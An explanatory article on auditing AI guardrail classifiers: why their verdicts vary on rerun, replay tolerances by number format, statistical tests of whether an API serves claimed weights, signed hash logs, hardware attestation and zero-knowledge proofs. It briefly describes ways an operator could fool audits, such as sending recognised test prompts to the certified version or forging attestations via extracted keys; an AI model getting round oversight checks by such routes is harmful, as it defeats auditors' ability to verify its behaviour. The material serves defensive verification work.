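Guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict have many more chances to diverge when rerun than those that give only a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested reasoning on competition maths problems across different batch sizes and chips, and the standard deviation of accuracy sometimes exceeded eight percentage points.

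### What a repeatable verdict costs

Thinking Machines Lab's fix, which the lab had not put much effort into speeding up, raised the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 42. Later systems apply the slower arithmetic only where it is needed. *LLM-42* (2026) checks only the requests that an operator marks as needing a repeatable answer. When one request in 11 was marked, it ran within 3% of normal speed. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the steps where the top two candidates are close.

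A guardrail developer could apply the same idea by rescoring requests near the threshold with batch-invariant arithmetic and letting the second score decide. The decisions most likely to change on replay would then be repeatable, and if 2% of requests score near the threshold, the added computing would be modest.

Exact replay works only on the same hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or software version may give a different value, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver updates as another cause. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with some answers so that customers can track such changes. The fingerprint is useful in a record but doesn't restore the old system, so the developer has to archive the software along with the weights and keep at least one machine of the old type. After several years that may be impossible, and the replay will then need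 a tolerance for small differences in the values.

### How close a replay has to come

Suppose the developer replays the student's question on the archived March version and gets 0.48. The original score was 0.53, so the question that was originally blocked is now allowed. Either the developer has restored the wrong version or rounding changed the score.

The developer converts both scores back to logit differences with z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.53 gives 0.12 and a score of 0.48 gives −0.08, so the two runs differ by 0.20. The developer then has to compare this gap with the differences that rounding alone produces.

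In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model alone and in batches of 32, and recorded how far the gap between the top two logits moved at each of 32,640 steps. The size of the change depended almost entirely on the number format. The table shows which scores could fall on either side of a 0.50 threshold, calculated from their figures.

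| Number format | 99.9% of differences were no larger than | Scores that rounding could push across 0.50 | Could rounding explain a difference of 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, fewer digits) | 0.375 | 0.407 to 0.593 | Yes |
| float16 (16 bits, more digits) | 0.047 | 0.488 to 0.512 | No |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.000055 | 0.49999 to 0.50001 | No |

A sensible tolerance, measured in logits, is the difference that only one in 1,000 repeat runs of the same version exceeds. If the student's guardrail used bfloat16, the replay is consistent with the March version, and her verdict was close enough that a repeat run could have reversed it. If it used float16, the developer should look for another cause, such as a missing rule or an earlier message left out of the context.

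A tolerance in logits is better than a fixed tolerance in scores. With bfloat16, a replay of a verdict that originally scored 0.97 should score between about 0.957 and 0.979. A fixed score tolerance of 0.09 would suit scores near 0.5, but here it would accept a replay of 0.90, which differs from the original by far more than rounding could explain.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's figures come from one model with half a billion parameters on one type of chip, so each developer has to measure its own, using a realistic mix of text lengths and batch sizes. In one of their tests, 512-token texts showed no differences at any batch size, but with 384-token texts, more than half the steps changed in batches of 8 and 16. A developer who tested only 512-token texts would set the tolerance at zero and then reject genuine replays. The developer should fix the tolerance in advance, as with acceptance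 criteria.

One replay within the tolerance is weak evidence, because a different version might also give about 0.48. The developer should replay perhaps 1,000 decisions from the same day. If the developer has restored the right version, about one replay should fall outside the tolerance. In both 16-bit formats about half the differences were exactly zero, so roughly half the replays should match exactly. Ten replays outside the tolerance, or hardly any exact matches, would suggest the wrong version or settings.

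For a guardrail that reasons in text, the developer can run the request 20 times and report how often the guardrail blocks it. Telling the student that the request was "blocked in 11 of 20 runs" is more honest than reporting either verdict alone.

### Comparing the live service with a reference

Because the developer has done all the checking so far, a customer or regulator may doubt that the version running today is the certified one, or that the archived "March version" is the one that ran in March.

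An outsider can check the live service without the developer's help by comparing its outputs with a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for language models:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect some ten answers to each from the service.
2. Collect the same number from a reference, which can be a public copy of the weights or the same service at an earlier date.
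3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sources:

distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between them)

5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

If answers match at 30 positions on average within each group but at only 24 between the groups, the distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If both groups came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

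In simulations, the test found changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. It usually detected even brief retraining, but it was weak at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at under a dollar per audit. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had published.

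A passed test means only that the tester found no difference on those prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service. The test also raises false alarms, and an auditor who tested an unchanged service every week at the usual 5% level would get two or three a year.

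Versions of a guardrail are easier to tell apart if they return scores, because retraining shifts most scores at least slightly. If the guardrail returns only verdicts, the auditor needs more items. An update that changes 1.2% of verdicts has a 95% chance of changing at least one in a set of 250. As in red-teaming, the auditor needs ordinary accounts and fresh prompts, so that the developer can't recognise the test prompts and send them to the certified version.

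This method can check a past version only if someone saved the guardrail's outputs at the time. An auditor who stored 250 scores on 12 March, for example, could run the same items through the archived version in November and compare the scores. Without saved outputs, the method can't help with the student's appeal.

### Signed hashes in a public log

To make its archive much harder to falsify, a developer can hash the weights, threshold, rules and policy text at each release, sign the hash with a private key, and add it to a public, append-only log. An auditor can later hash the archived files and compare the result with the log entry. If the developer has altered even one number in the weights, the hashes will not match.

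The same method can protect decision records. Every evening the developer hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes only that hash. With 100,000 records, the developer can later prove that the student's record was among them by supplying 17 other hashes, which take up 544 bytes. Web browsers already rely on public logs with this structure to catch fraudulent website certificates, so the technology is mature and costs very little.

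The log proves that a file or record existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the record was true. A dishonest developer could log version 3 and run version 4, although it would have to start lying before it knew which verdicts anyone would dispute. It could also show different logs to different people, so independent organisations need to keep copies and compare them.

A permanent log can be compatible with deletion if it stores only a hash of each record, while the record itself, kept elsewhere, holds the request and a long random value. Once the record is deleted, nobody can link the remaining hash to a guess at the request's text.

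### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation can connect the logged version to the machine that runs it. Some processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer and can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The check works as follows:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and the software hashes the weights and settings.
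2. The auditor sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
3. The processor signs the hashes together with that number.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against the public log.

To cover past verdicts, the protected software can also sign each decision record when the record is created. The student's record would then include evidence that a particular set of weights produced the score. Apple already combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. Apple's devices send these requests only to servers that prove they are running software listed in the log.

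The system adds fairly little overhead once it is running. In 2024 benchmarks on Nvidia's H100 chips, the slowdown was below 7% for most language-model queries. Setting up the system takes much more work than running it, because every file that can change a verdict must be hashed. If the guardrail loads an unhashed rule file after startup, the attestation will still look valid.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers with recent Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. This matters more to an auditor than to most cloud customers, who mostly worry about outsiders without physical access, because the developer being audited may own the building where the servers run. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when an independent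 company hosts the machines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a guardrail, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. When somebody disputes a verdict, the developer runs the guardrail on that request and produces a proof that the committed weights give that score. The auditor can check the proof quickly, without seeing the weights or trusting any chip manufacturer.

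Producing the proof is slow. In 2024, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. If proving time is proportional to model size, each proof for a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters, like Sangfor's, would take about two minutes. That is too slow for 100,000 requests a day but fast enough for a few appeals, and newer systems may well be faster.

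The proof covers only the calculation that the developer has translated into the proof system, not any rules or text processing outside it. These systems work with whole numbers, so the proved score may differ slightly from the live guardrail's score, which could change a verdict near the threshold. The commitment also has to date from before the dispute, or the developer could pick whichever weights gave the answer it wanted. Even an early commitment doesn't show that the live service used those weights in March.

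For most appeals, a simpler arrangement is enough. The developer logs its hashes, and an auditor under a confidentiality agreement checks the archived version against the log and replays the request. Zero-knowledge proofs are worthwhile only when the developer won't show the weights to anyone. Customers whose provider refuses to cooperate can use only statistical comparison.

### A proven verdict can still be wrong

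None of these methods shows that a verdict was right. If a guardrail misclassifies toxicology questions, replaying them will reproduce the errors, and a zero-knowledge proof will show only that the guardrail's computation was carried out correctly.

In the student's case, the log confirms that her record is genuine, and the replay shows that the March version could have either blocked or allowed her question. Human reviewers should decide whether the question was harmful by reading it with the surrounding conversation and applying the policy that was in force in March. If that policy allowed educational questions about poisons, the block was a mistake and she should get her account back, regardless of how today's version classifies the question.

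The developer should then look for other people in the same position. With a bfloat16 guardrail and a threshold of 0.50, anyone whose request scored between 0.50 and about 0.59 in March might have got through if the system had been more or less busy. Most of them will not have appealed, and the developer can find them only if it still has the records.
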